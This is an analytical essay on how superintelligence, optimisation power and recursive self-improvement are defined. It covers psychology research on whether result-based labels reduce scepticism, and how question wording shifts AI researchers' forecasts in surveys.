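# Defining superintelligence and recursive self-improvement by observable features rather than outcomes

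## The terms and three ways to define them

Researchers use the terms superintelligence, optimisation power and recursive self-improvement to discuss AI that would outdo people at most intellectual work, and how it might come about. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Optimisation power is how strongly a process pushes the world towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to make better AI, which then helps more in turn. All three definitions depend largely on what a system or process achieves. People disagree about whether this is a sensible way to define a technology that is still partly in the future, or whether it builds an unstated forecast into the terms.

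### One system, three descriptions

Suppose a company finishes a new AI system and three of its employees describe it to a visitor. An engineer says it is a neural network with two trillion parameters, trained with 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and that 50,000 copies run in one data centre with permission to edit the company's training code. A tester says it completed 410 of 500 programming tasks it had not encountered before, with eight hours for each and no human help. The head of communications says it will double the pace of AI research within a year.

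A feature-based definition uses the engineer's facts, which are about a system's construction and resources. If "frontier system" means any system whose developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, the visitor can tell today whether a system qualifies by checking the training logs. To judge how good the system is, he also needs a theory connecting operations to ability, and that theory may be wrong. *Adjectives from the Future*, an essay for readers of the forum LessWrong, illustrates the problem with buildings. Steel-reinforced concrete gives us some reason to expect that a building will survive an earthquake, because it has done well before. Green brick is just as easy to see but gives us no reason to expect either outcome.

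The tester's figures belong to a performance-based definition: scores on stated tasks under stated conditions. The visitor can read the record now, or ask to run the tasks again. He should look hard at the conditions, since 410 tasks in eight hours each is a different result from 410 in eight minutes each, and neither means much if the answers were in the training data. A recorded score already exists when someone cites it, so it is an observable feature of the system, just as the number of operations is. (An observable feature is anything about a system that one can check at the moment of describing it.)

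An effect-based definition classifies a system by what it does to the world, so the visitor has to wait before he can apply it. In a year he can try to measure whether research sped up, but he will also have to work out how much of the change came from the system, because the company probably hired people and bought chips in the same year. Still, the effect is presumably what he came to ask about, and he can't determine it from the engineer's numbers or the tester's.

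Now suppose the company markets the product as a "research-accelerating system" and tells the visitor nothing else. That is a result-based description, which names a future result and no observable feature, like "weight-loss programme". An effect-based definition doesn't have to be used this way. A historian who calls the system research-accelerating ten years later, after comparing the laboratories that had it with those that did not, reports something that happened. The difficulty comes from applying the word early. (The essay also claims that such names make listeners less sceptical, which is a hypothesis about psychology and needs evidence of its own.)

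### Where the terms come from

The modern definitions descend from one that the statistician I. J. Good gave in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine of any design could meet this definition. Good expected the machine to be an artificial neural net with a huge number of parts working at once, but he left this out of the definition and conceded that so much parallel working might be unnecessary.

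Good then inferred that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". His definition supports part of this argument. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, and it was the best they could do, then a designer who far surpasses people should be able to build a better one. But the definition doesn't specify how much better the successor would be, or how much harder each further improvement becomes, so it is compatible with a series of ever smaller gains.

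The philosopher David Chalmers later stated a premise that would help to fill the gap. His 2010 "proportionality thesis", quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), is that a gain in intelligence, or at least a gain of the right kind, always brings a matching gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. This is an empirical claim and could be false.

Good used his definition again to value the machine. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and wrote that an ultraintelligent machine is "by definition" worth far more, although that worth could be positive or negative. This doesn't follow, because Good had defined the machine by its intellectual performance, while its worth is an effect that depends on who uses it and for what.

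The word "superintelligence" owes much of its present meaning to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, meant by it an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. He deliberately left open what it would run on: a digital computer, a network of them, even cultured brain tissue. (Later writers have filled in "much" and "practically every" in different ways.)

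His forecast, though, relies heavily on a feature, processing capacity. Bostrom put the human brain's capacity between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second and worked out when supercomputers would reach it. For the higher figure, he estimated about 2015 if computing speed doubled every 12 months, and 2024 if it doubled every 18. Anyone could check whether a machine had reached that capacity, but this alone would not make it a superintelligence, as Bostrom recognised when he added that software was also necessary.

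Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was an early source for the other two terms. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described a "seed AI", an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. He distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. Human culture improves itself weakly, because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge but human brains stay roughly constant. In strong self-improvement, each gain also makes the system doing the improving more intelligent. This is close to a feature-based definition, because one could in principle check which of its own parts a system has changed and whether the changes made it a better designer. Other authors apply the term "recursive self-improvement" much more loosely, including to processes in which people still take part.

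*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the best-known formulation of optimisation power. The power is greater when a smaller share of all possible outcomes is at least as good, by some preference ordering, as the one that came about. An outcome in the top 1/1,024 of the possibilities scores ten bits, because halving the possibilities ten times leaves 1/1,024 of them. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use the phrase more broadly, for the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

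The vocabulary has kept growing. Cunningham collects definitions from 28 publications, beginning with Good, and finds that nobody took up most of the terms after they were coined. The collection contains all three kinds of definition. Stephen Omohundro's self-improving AI of 2007 "understands its own behavior" and can change itself in order to improve, so its definition is mostly about construction. The "superhuman coder" in the scenario *AI 2027* is defined by performance. It can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The economist William Nordhaus defined his Singularity by an outcome, the time when economic growth crosses 20 per cent a year, without mentioning any AI system.

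### What "capable of" claims

Some phrases fall between performance and effect, most commonly "capable of." *Adjectives from the Future* contrasts a "Sudoku-solving program" with a program that solved a set of easy and medium Sudoku puzzles. The second description reports an event, while calling the program Sudoku-solving, or capable of solving Sudoku, makes a claim about what it would do with puzzles it hasn't been given yet. Such phrases are in the present tense but are partly about the future, as when we call a glass fragile before it has ever broken.

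We shouldn't reject the phrase on those grounds, because a track record can support it. Suppose the program solved all 50 puzzles drawn at random from a large collection. A program that fails on 6 per cent of the collection would solve 50 in a row less than one time in twenty, so we can be fairly confident that this one fails less often than that. We can't say the same about hard puzzles if the collection had none. The essay makes a similar allowance for "sleeping pills". We can reasonably accept the name from a doctor who knows that the pills contain benzodiazepine and that benzodiazepine usually works. The doctor has no such record for a brand-new formula.

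Calling a system "capable of X" is therefore less informative the further X is from what the system has already done. In a 2026 piece for the AI company Anthropic, excerpted by Cunningham, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark apply the term recursive self-improvement to an AI "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and add that "we are not there yet". To argue that a system had that capability before it built a successor, a developer would have to point to smaller achievements, perhaps parts of the training code that it rewrote or small models that it trained from start to finish. People would then argue about whether success at those tasks carries over to the whole job. A failed attempt wouldn't settle the matter either, since the same system might succeed with more time, more computing power or better instructions.

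### Vague, circular or impossible to check

Critics often call these terms ill-defined without elaborating. The complaint can mean at least three things, each of which needs a different fix.

A term is vague if it has borderline cases that no further fact about the system would settle. "Much smarter" and "practically every field" are both vague. We could know every score a system had ever earned and still not know whether it was *much* smarter than the best humans. Vague terms such as "tall" are still usable because some cases are clear, and a pocket calculator is clearly not a superintelligence. We can remove the vagueness by setting a threshold, but the choice will be somewhat arbitrary. Nordhaus set his threshold for the Singularity at 20 per cent growth a year, while Tom Davidson, also in Cunningham's collection, reserved "explosive growth" for more than 30 per cent a year in gross world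 product. A world economy growing at 25 per cent a year would meet Nordhaus's definition but not Davidson's, and I doubt anyone would learn much from arguing over which of them was right.

A definition is circular if we can tell that a term applies only by looking at the thing the term is meant to explain. *Adjectives from the Future* makes this charge against a passage on car design, which says that hitting a target as small as a working car among all possible arrangements of parts requires a powerful optimisation process. The essay calls this a "null statement" because, if "powerful" just means that the product is highly optimised, we learn only that highly optimised things come from processes that produce them. The charge is partly right, since the passage doesn't help us predict which process will produce a good car. But the passage does make one substantive claim, that working cars are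 a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, so chance is a poor explanation for them.

People can also avoid the circularity, which comes from how they use the term, by measuring power with evidence separate from the outcome in question. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes using some of the evidence to infer what a mind prefers and how powerful it is, then using both to predict outcomes that were not part of that evidence. For example, someone who rates a chess program on a hundred games and then predicts that it will beat its next opponent has made a claim that the next game can refute.

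Adding a number to an effect-based definition makes it more precise, but it may still be impossible to check in advance. Yudkowsky's measure has an exact value once someone supplies the preference ordering and a way of weighing the possible outcomes, but he concedes that nobody will be able to calculate it for the vast majority of real-world problems. He defends it as a standard to aim at, like the ideal rules of inference that statisticians value but can only approximate. The problem is milder for Nordhaus's threshold, which economists could check from growth figures, though only after the growth had happened.

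### Operational definitions

An operational definition specifies a procedure for deciding whether a term applies. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept such as length means nothing more than the set of operations by which we measure it, but one can use operational definitions without accepting that view. To define "superhuman at programming" operationally, for example, one might give a system and twenty professional programmers 200 tasks that the developer has never seen, with eight hours for each task, and call the system superhuman if it completes more tasks than the best of the twenty. Two people who disagree about AI in general could run this test and get the same answer.

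They could also both think it was the wrong test. The procedure omits working with colleagues, deciding which program is worth writing, and maintaining it for five years, and including different tasks might reverse the result. An operational definition specifies what to count, but people can still disagree about whether that count captures what they meant by the term.

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, mattmacdermott (2023) points out that "information" was an informal notion until Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication supplied measures with clear operational interpretations. An amount of information in bits corresponds to the average number of binary digits an engineer can use to encode messages. The post raises the possibility that optimisation could be given similar measures. Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation is already expressed in bits, but for most real problems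 there is still no procedure that anyone could carry out to calculate it.

An operational definition can also be based on something other than the system itself. Paul Christiano's 2018 account of "slow takeoff", as Cunningham excerpts it, requires world output to double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. "Fast takeoff" means that this condition is not met. Output figures would give a definite answer once either doubling had occurred, but a laboratory could not use this definition to test a system before release.

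## Does naming a thing by its result make people less sceptical?

A result-based description leaves out how a thing works. This does harm mainly when listeners don't notice the gap and ask about it, and *Adjectives from the Future* claims that they often don't. Pradeep_Kumar posted the essay on LessWrong on 11 August 2019. It offers examples but no experiment. Psychologists have run experiments on related questions, which give some idea of whether the claim is true.

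### The argument of the essay

The essay starts with a friend who says he is on a weight-loss programme. The author's first reaction is that of course he will weigh less in three months, since he is on a weight-loss programme. If the friend had said that he runs for half an hour a day, we could have compared this with what we know about running. But he told us only the predicted result, and his programme could even be one that makes him gain weight, such as eating large cheese pizzas.

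The author generalises this into a hypothesis that people who hear an adjective describing a future event, and see no current features, are more likely to accept that the event will happen than people who see some features. He later edited the essay to clarify that he didn't think such names convince anyone completely. With buildings, too, he readily accepts the description "earthquake-resistant", but "steel-reinforced concrete" only makes him lean towards the same conclusion.

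He gives two reasons why a bare name might make us less sceptical. First, it gives us nothing to object to. If someone tells us that lemonade makes him lose weight, we ask for evidence, but we might accept "a weight-loss drink" if we don't know what is in the glass. Second, we may trust the speaker. When a politician calls something a drug-prevention programme, we assume that he knows what it involves, such as border checks, and has seen it work before. As with the doctor's sleeping pills, this trust is reasonable only if he has past results to go on.

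Naming a thing by its result can also hurt the person who uses the name. If a friend says he has bought an ab machine from a telemarketer, we will tell him what we think is wrong with it. But if he mentions only a weight-loss programme, we have nothing to correct, and he may keep using the machine. This part of the argument is stronger than the hypothesis because it doesn't assume that people are gullible. People can't criticise a plan they haven't heard, although they could ask what it is.

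*Adjectives from the Future* then applies this to AI. When someone asks whether a brain emulation (software that reproduces the workings of a brain) would be conscious, the author's immediate response is yes, because brains are conscious and an emulation is supposed to behave like one. He suggests asking instead about "a DARPA Grand Challenge-winning program", software that won a race for driverless vehicles. We then see how large the gap is between winning the race and being conscious. But the substitution also changes the subject, because a driving program is a much weaker candidate for consciousness than a working copy of a brain, whatever we call them.

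His example for "optimization power" is the passage on car design. He found himself agreeing with it, although he considers it circular. If he had read instead that designing a car takes one teraflop of computing power (a trillion operations per second), he would immediately have asked whether that was too little or too much. He concludes that, in such a new field, we should be careful with the terms "optimization power", "superintelligence" and "self-improving AI".

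He argues only for the first of these. One could easily make a similar argument about "self-improving AI", since anyone who accepts the name already accepts that the improvement will happen. Suppose the developer said instead that the program edits its own training code and keeps any change that raises its score on a fixed set of 500 tasks. We would want to know whether it will run out of useful changes, and whether a higher score on those tasks makes it better at anything else.

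The argument is harder to apply to "superintelligence", because people mostly use the word for a system that nobody has built. We can accept that "a superintelligence could cure cancer" without believing that anyone will ever build one. The word is more likely to mislead when somebody attaches it to a particular project, because "our superintelligence programme", like "my weight-loss programme", names the project by its intended result.

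The author doesn't want to ban naming things by their results, but he would challenge such names when someone uses them to pitch for a big investment.

His evidence is his own reaction to phrases he collected from news reports and books. Many of the comparisons are also loaded, because almost any name would sound more promising than the descriptions he chose. He contrasts "drug-prevention program" with adverts that say "Don't do drugs!", and "Comfort Zone Expansion", a self-improvement technique, with lying on the pavement for 30 seconds.

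### Objections from the commenters

One commenter took such names as statements of purpose rather than predictions. To this reader, a weight-loss programme is one meant to produce weight loss, whether or not it succeeds. The author agreed that people allow for failure, but repeated that they are visibly more sceptical when they hear about 15 minutes on the ab machine than when they hear about a weight-loss programme.

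The objection matters more than this reply suggests, because a stated purpose is evidence about the result. People who are trying to lose weight presumably lose it more often than people who aren't. Someone who expects more from a weight-loss drink than from lemonade may be reasoning well, since he has learned that somebody designed or chose the drink for that purpose. To show that the name itself has an effect, we would have to compare two descriptions that both reveal the purpose.

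Another commenter pointed out that an organisation can keep its purpose while changing its methods. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes mosquito nets because it thinks they work best, but it wouldn't change its mission if something else worked better. The author had suggested the name "Mosquito Nets to Fight Malaria", which includes both the method and the goal, but he conceded that renaming a foundation every time it changed tactics would be costly. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence has the same advantage as the foundation's current name, since he left open what the intellect would run on.

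Names can also group things usefully. "Environmental protection legislation" covers fuel taxes, bans on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and subsidies for solar panels. As a commenter observed, a politician who supports one of these is more likely to support the others. The name therefore helps us predict votes, but the essay's concern was that people use it to predict clean air.

The most technical objection concerned "optimization power" itself. If a black box produces an excellent aeroplane when we put in the word "aeroplane", and an excellent wind turbine when we put in "wind turbine", we would expect a good car when we put in "car", even though we know nothing about what is inside. The commenter compared this with physical fitness. Running speed, jumping height and the weight a person can lift are strongly correlated, so we can compress them into a single number and lose only some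 of the information. When we see Bob jump a long way and conclude that he is fit and can probably lift weights, the word "fit" carries information about those correlations.

The author answered that all these names are shorthand for a track record, and that a name with such a record is as harmless as "sleeping pill" from a doctor. He objected to names that have no record yet, such as "environmental protection" for an untested law that subsidises Teslas. He would predict from the black box's record that it will make a good car, but not necessarily a good film or laptop, and he saw no need to add that it has optimisation power. In chess he would use an Elo rating, which is based on a player's past results. A higher rating predicts a win and also prompts useful questions about the variant of chess, the past matches and the player's recent form.

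Accepting this reply means giving up much of the original claim. An Elo rating summarises many results in one number and describes nothing about how the player thinks. If the author accepts Elo ratings, he can object only to result-based terms that go beyond the results so far. Whether "optimisation power" does so depends on how well success at one kind of task predicts success at another. An athlete's success at one kind of task often predicts success at others, but a chess program with a very high Elo rating can't design a car.

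### How sceptical should a listener be?

Neither the essay nor the comments include a calculation of what a well-informed listener would believe. Suppose that three-quarters of the things people call weight-loss programmes are diet or exercise plans, and that 40 per cent of the people on them lose five kilograms. The rest are gadgets, and 4 per cent of their users lose that much. A listener who knows these figures and hears only the name "weight-loss programme" should put the friend's chance of losing five kilograms at 31 per cent (0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 4).

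If he then learns that the friend is on a diet, his estimate should rise to 40 per cent, and if he learns about the ab machine, it should fall to 4. The two estimates, weighted by how common each case is, still average 31 per cent. Learning the features should therefore make him more sceptical in some cases and less in others, with no change on average.

The hypothesis is interesting if people who hear only the name "weight-loss programme" give a higher probability that it works than the average probability people give when they see the features of the various programmes with that name. Showing that the name sounds better than an ab machine isn't enough, because it should sound better. None of the experiments below compared these two probabilities, but several are relevant to why the first might be higher.

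### Names that seem to explain

In Molière's play *Le Malade imaginaire* (1673), a doctor asks a student why opium makes people sleep. The student answers that opium contains a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to stupefy the senses, and the chorus applauds him. A dormitive virtue seems to be just a power to make people sleep, so the answer repeats the question. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, note that the answer may be less empty than it looks. The medieval scholars whom Molière was mocking thought that such words referred to real powers inside the object. On that reading, the student has at least claimed that the cause is in the opium. The passage on car design can be defended in a similar way, because it at least rules out chance.

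Giffin and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether people find an explanation of behaviour more satisfying when it gives the behaviour a name. Each experiment had 160 American adults, recruited on Mechanical Turk, and each person read one short story. In one story, a man takes an expensive painting from his office after a co-worker jokingly tells him to. Half the readers learned that he has "Depathapy", a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. The other half learned about the tendency but not the name. The researchers had invented the word, so it gave no extra information, but readers who saw it found the explanation more satisfying. The average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.40 with the name and 3.40 without.

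The second experiment said that Randy has a condition "defined by" the tendency, and the name still helped (4.39 against 3.58). The third said that the condition "causes" the tendency, and here the name made no significant difference. The researchers infer that a name satisfies people because it leads them to assume a hidden cause, so it adds nothing once somebody has stated that there is one. (For the third experiment the paper prints averages of 4.08 with the name and 3.74 without. The 3.74 is probably a misprint for about 4.3, since the paper also reports that unnamed explanations did better here than in the second experiment by 0.41 standard deviations.)

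Some of the other questions were closer to forecasting. Readers judged how likely another person with the same tendency was to behave as Randy did, and the name raised the average rating from 4.29 to 5.31 in the first experiment and from 5.04 to 5.49 in the second. They also judged whether Randy would have obeyed commands five years earlier and might do so five years later. Here the name made almost no difference in the first experiment (5.57 against 5.55) and a small one in the second (5.65 against 5.27). So a name can make people more confident that a pattern will continue, but it doesn't do so reliably.

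A Russian replication with the same main title, *The Explanatory Effect of a Label* (2022), gave translations of the stories to 314 people. The name again made the explanations more satisfying and raised expectations that other people would act alike. It did not increase belief in a common cause, which does not fit well with the idea that people infer a hidden cause. The replication suggests that an unfamiliar medical-sounding word leads readers to treat the behaviour as an illness and apply what they already know about illnesses.

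In a follow-up, 133 students read a story and answered the questions a week later. Many had forgotten the word "depathapy" and wrote "disease" or "kleptomania" instead. The name still affected their expectations about other people, but the paper lists no significant effect on how satisfying they found the explanation. The sample was too small to show that the effect on satisfaction had faded.

In these studies, both groups of readers saw the same description of Randy's behaviour and one group also saw a name, whereas in the essay's examples the name replaces the description. Unlike the essay's names, the invented word also didn't refer to a future result.

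*Tautological formal explanations* (Aslanov and Guerra, 2023) made a more relevant comparison, between a result-based word and a real mechanism. The analysis covered 48 students in Chile and 48 in Russia, who rated three kinds of explanation for 24 facts. For example, one explanation said that alcohol promotes cancer because it is a substance that promotes cancer. Another said that it is a carcinogen, which means the same thing. The third said that the products of its metabolism damage the DNA in cells. In Chile the average ratings were about 3.2 for the open tautology, 4.1 for the label and 5.5 for the mechanism, and in Russia they were about 2.7, 4.5 and 5.5. Students who knew what the labels meant did not seem more critical than those who didn't, but the study was small.

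A word such as "carcinogen" can therefore make a circular answer look better, which fits the essay's argument. But the students were even happier with an answer that described how alcohol works. If this carries over to predictions, a salesman might be more convincing if he said that his pill slows activity in part of the brain than if he called it a sleeping pill.

How widely a word is used also matters. Babak Hemmatian and Steven Sloman reported in 2018 that people find commonly used labels explanatory even when the labels are empty. Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman tested this with medical diagnoses in *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?* (2020). In one scenario, a psychiatrist asks two colleagues why a patient has unfounded worries about parasites, and one answers that the patient has "perreptophobia". In some versions, mental-health experts had accepted this name, and in others, the two colleagues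 had just made it up. All versions stated that nothing else was known about perreptophobia. The 361 respondents still rated the accepted name as a better answer.

In the next experiment, with 360 people, some versions stated that the symptoms occur together by accident and have no shared cause. Respondents acknowledged this, but they were still more inclined to believe in a shared cause when the name was widely used. Mental-health professionals thought poorly of empty labels in general but still preferred the widely used ones. They stopped when the researchers pointed out the difference, while laypeople continued to prefer them.

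People don't seem to notice that they do this. In two of the experiments in *Explaining without Information*, most participants couldn't report that common use of a word had influenced their judgement. Hemmatian and Sloman think the habit arose because a community that uses a word often does know something useful about the thing. *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities* (Molnar and Sloman, 2025) reports a similar pattern in four experiments with American partisans. They rated circular explanations as more informative when either party commonly used the label, and they were more persuaded when that party was their own.

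None of these experiments used AI terms, but the results suggest that a familiar term will sound more explanatory than a new one. "Recursive self-improvement" caught on, unlike most of the terms that Cunningham collected. If someone asks why a system will get better so fast, "because it is capable of recursive self-improvement" should sound like a better answer than the same sentence with a newly coined phrase, even to people who learn nothing more from it. It should sound best to people in a community that uses the term every day.

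### Imagining an outcome and breaking it into parts

The work on labels mostly concerns explanations of things that have already happened, but other studies look directly at probability judgements. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group thought the victory it had imagined more likely than the other group did (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Derek Koehler reviewed this and many similar studies in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and concluded that people become more confident in a hypothesis when a task requires them to treat it as true for a while, for example by imagining it or explaining how it could happen.

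This is probably the best evidence for the essay's hypothesis. If the phrase "weight-loss programme" makes us picture a thinner friend, we may then think that outcome more likely. However, Carroll's participants were told to imagine something, and a person who hears the phrase in conversation may picture nothing. Koehler's conclusion also applies to explanations, which usually need features. Someone who works out how half an hour of running leads to weight loss may become just as convinced as someone who hears a promising name.

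Amos Tversky and Koehler gave a more formal reason to doubt the essay's remedy in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge the probability of a description of an event, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. The judged probability that hypothesis A holds rather than hypothesis B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) is the support for A, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The theory adds that support tends to grow when we "unpack" a description by listing the cases that it covers. If A covers A₁ and A₂ and nothing else, then s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂), because the list reminds us of possibilities that we had overlooked or underrated.

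In one study, Stanford students put the probability that a death was due to natural causes at 58 per cent on average. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and the average estimates added up to 73 per cent.

Suppose someone gives a support of 2 to the claim that AI will outdo people at nearly all intellectual work by 2040, and a support of 2 to the claim that it won't. His probability is 50 per cent. We then split the same outcome into four routes: larger versions of present systems, a new kind of algorithm, AI that designs better AI, and any other route. If he gives these supports of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, the total is 3.5 and his probability rises to 3.5/5.5, or about 64 per cent. More detail has made him less sceptical even though he has learned no new facts, which is the opposite of what the essay expects.

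But support theory doesn't refute the hypothesis, because it concerns a different kind of detail. It applies when an outcome is broken into parts, as in a list of the routes to it. Learning that a friend runs for half an hour a day doesn't break the outcome into parts. We learn which route he has taken and have to judge how well it works, and the theory makes no direct prediction about that judgement.

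Unpacking can also lower people's probability estimates when the examples are poor. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004), Sloman and colleagues found that people thought death from disease less likely when the question listed a few uncommon fatal diseases "or any other disease" than when it just asked about disease. The essay's ab machine and anti-drug adverts are similarly poor examples. Together, these results suggest that mentioning features can raise or lower people's estimates, depending largely on which features the speaker chooses.

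### A direct test

To test the hypothesis properly, researchers could start with 40 real programmes whose results are known from randomised trials, such as diets, courses for prisoners and schemes to reduce drug use. They would choose the programmes at random from all those with a given name, so that nobody could select the silly ones. Each participant would read about one programme and estimate the probability of a stated result, such as the average dieter losing at least three kilograms in three months.

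Some participants would see only the name ("a weight-loss programme"), and others only the purpose, in words that make no promise ("a programme whose designers want people to lose weight"). A third group would see the purpose and the features, and a fourth the name and the features. If the hypothesis is right, people who see only the name should give higher estimates, on average over all 40 programmes, than people who see the purpose and the features. If estimates differed between the name-only and purpose-only groups, that would show that the wording itself has an effect. If the name still raised estimates when the features were shown, advice to "ask for the features" would only partly help.

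Because the true results are known, the researchers could also check which group came closest to them. This matters because the less sceptical group could also be the more accurate one, if most programmes work better than they sound. The study would need about 400 people in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points in people's answers.

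The same design would work for AI. One group would read about "a self-improving coding system", and another about a program that rewrites its own instructions and keeps whichever version passes the most tests. Both would estimate how many more tests it passes after ten rounds, and the researchers could run the program to check the estimates. Surveys of AI researchers can't replace this comparison, because their questions name different results but don't list features instead.

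## How the choice of definition changes AI forecasts

Surveys of AI researchers show how much forecasts change with the wording of the target. Forecasts should change when the new wording describes a different event, but they sometimes also change when the event is the same or nearly the same, because of how the question is phrased.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, from autumn 2023, which 2,778 researchers answered, 15 per cent of those contacted. Grace and colleagues asked in two ways when AI would outdo people at everything.

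One question, with 1,714 answers, was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, with 774 answers, was about "full automation of labour", which arrives when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both definitions excluded work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage, and concerned feasibility rather than adoption.

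Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's pairs and averaged the curves. The average reaches 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2116 for full automation of labour.

High-level machine intelligence and full automation should arrive at almost the same time. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. But its forecast date is 69 years later. The first survey had the same inconsistency. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that its 352 respondents put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away, in 2061, and full automation 122 years away.

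The gap remained in the fourth round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives forecasts of 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, from 1,580 respondents. The date for every task has moved 19 years earlier since 2016, but even the latest gap between the two wordings, 56 years, is almost three times as large as that shift. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these venues, and the answers predate the models of 2025 and 2026.

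Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they list some possible causes. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or forecast adoption despite being instructed not to.

Adoption alone probably can't account for so many years. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* forecasts feasibility and adoption separately. It gives an even chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and then an even chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within the following ten years. On these estimates, confusing feasibility with adoption would add roughly a decade to a forecast, though the survey's respondents may expect much slower adoption.

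The order of the questions seems like a better explanation. Before they gave a date for full automation, respondents forecast when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Answering these questions brings the obstacles to mind, and according to support theory, listing obstacles should make delay seem more likely. AI Impacts could test this by asking the same preliminary questions before both versions.

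### Asking for a year or a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the answer. They gave half the respondents a fixed set of years and asked for the probability that AI would reach a milestone by each. They gave the other half fixed probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and asked for the years. Respondents given years put a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while those given probabilities put it 17 years away. Both groups were forecasting the same event, so the difference is purely an effect of wording. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, and the published date of 2047 gives them equal weight.

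Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the answers as respondents had typed them, before any curve-fitting. These are some of the medians:

| Median answer in 2023 | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until an even chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

Respondents who supplied years put the 50 per cent point for "every task" at 20 years, while those who supplied probabilities gave it only a 30 per cent chance by then. The median chance for every task at 20 years was 15 times the median chance for every occupation.

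Adamczewski worried that readers would pick whichever date suited them, and there is some evidence that they do. Of the first 20 articles Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey, seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave the dates for both tasks and occupations. He therefore recommends pooling the two sets of answers with equal weight. Together with his other changes to the method, this gives a 50% chance by 2073.

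A single pooled date makes it harder to cherry-pick a forecast, but if many respondents read the question about occupations as one about adoption, that date averages forecasts of different things. Adamczewski concedes in a footnote that a purist might call expert opinion on this "undefined or unstable", and that objection seems reasonable.

The survey's questions about catastrophe have a similar fault. The median answer was 5 per cent among the 1,321 respondents who gave the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It was 10 per cent among another 661, who gave the probability that this will happen because people are unable to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so a catastrophe with that cause can't be more likely than one with any AI-related cause.

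### When the events really differ

Forecasts can reasonably differ because they set different thresholds. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences about the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median forecasts gave an even chance that AI could automate 90 per cent of these tasks in 25 years and 99 per cent in 50 years. AI can't reach the 99 per cent threshold before the 90 per cent one. We usually say that a superintelligence outperforms people at "nearly all" cognitive tasks. If these forecasts are any guide, taking "nearly all" to mean 99 per cent rather than 90 could push back its forecast arrival by decades.

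The word "far" in "far exceeds humans" may affect forecasts about as much. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after high-level machine intelligence, and a 60 per cent chance after 30 years.

Two groups can also use the same abbreviation for different events. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for "human-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, which AI Impacts uses to mean high-level machine intelligence. The AI Futures Project defines it as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, and does not mention cost. A machine that is very expensive to run and can't wire a house could therefore count towards the 2030 forecast but not towards AI Impacts' 2042. The AI Futures respondents had also chosen to join a forecasting exercise, so the 12-year gap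 reflects differences in both definition and respondents.

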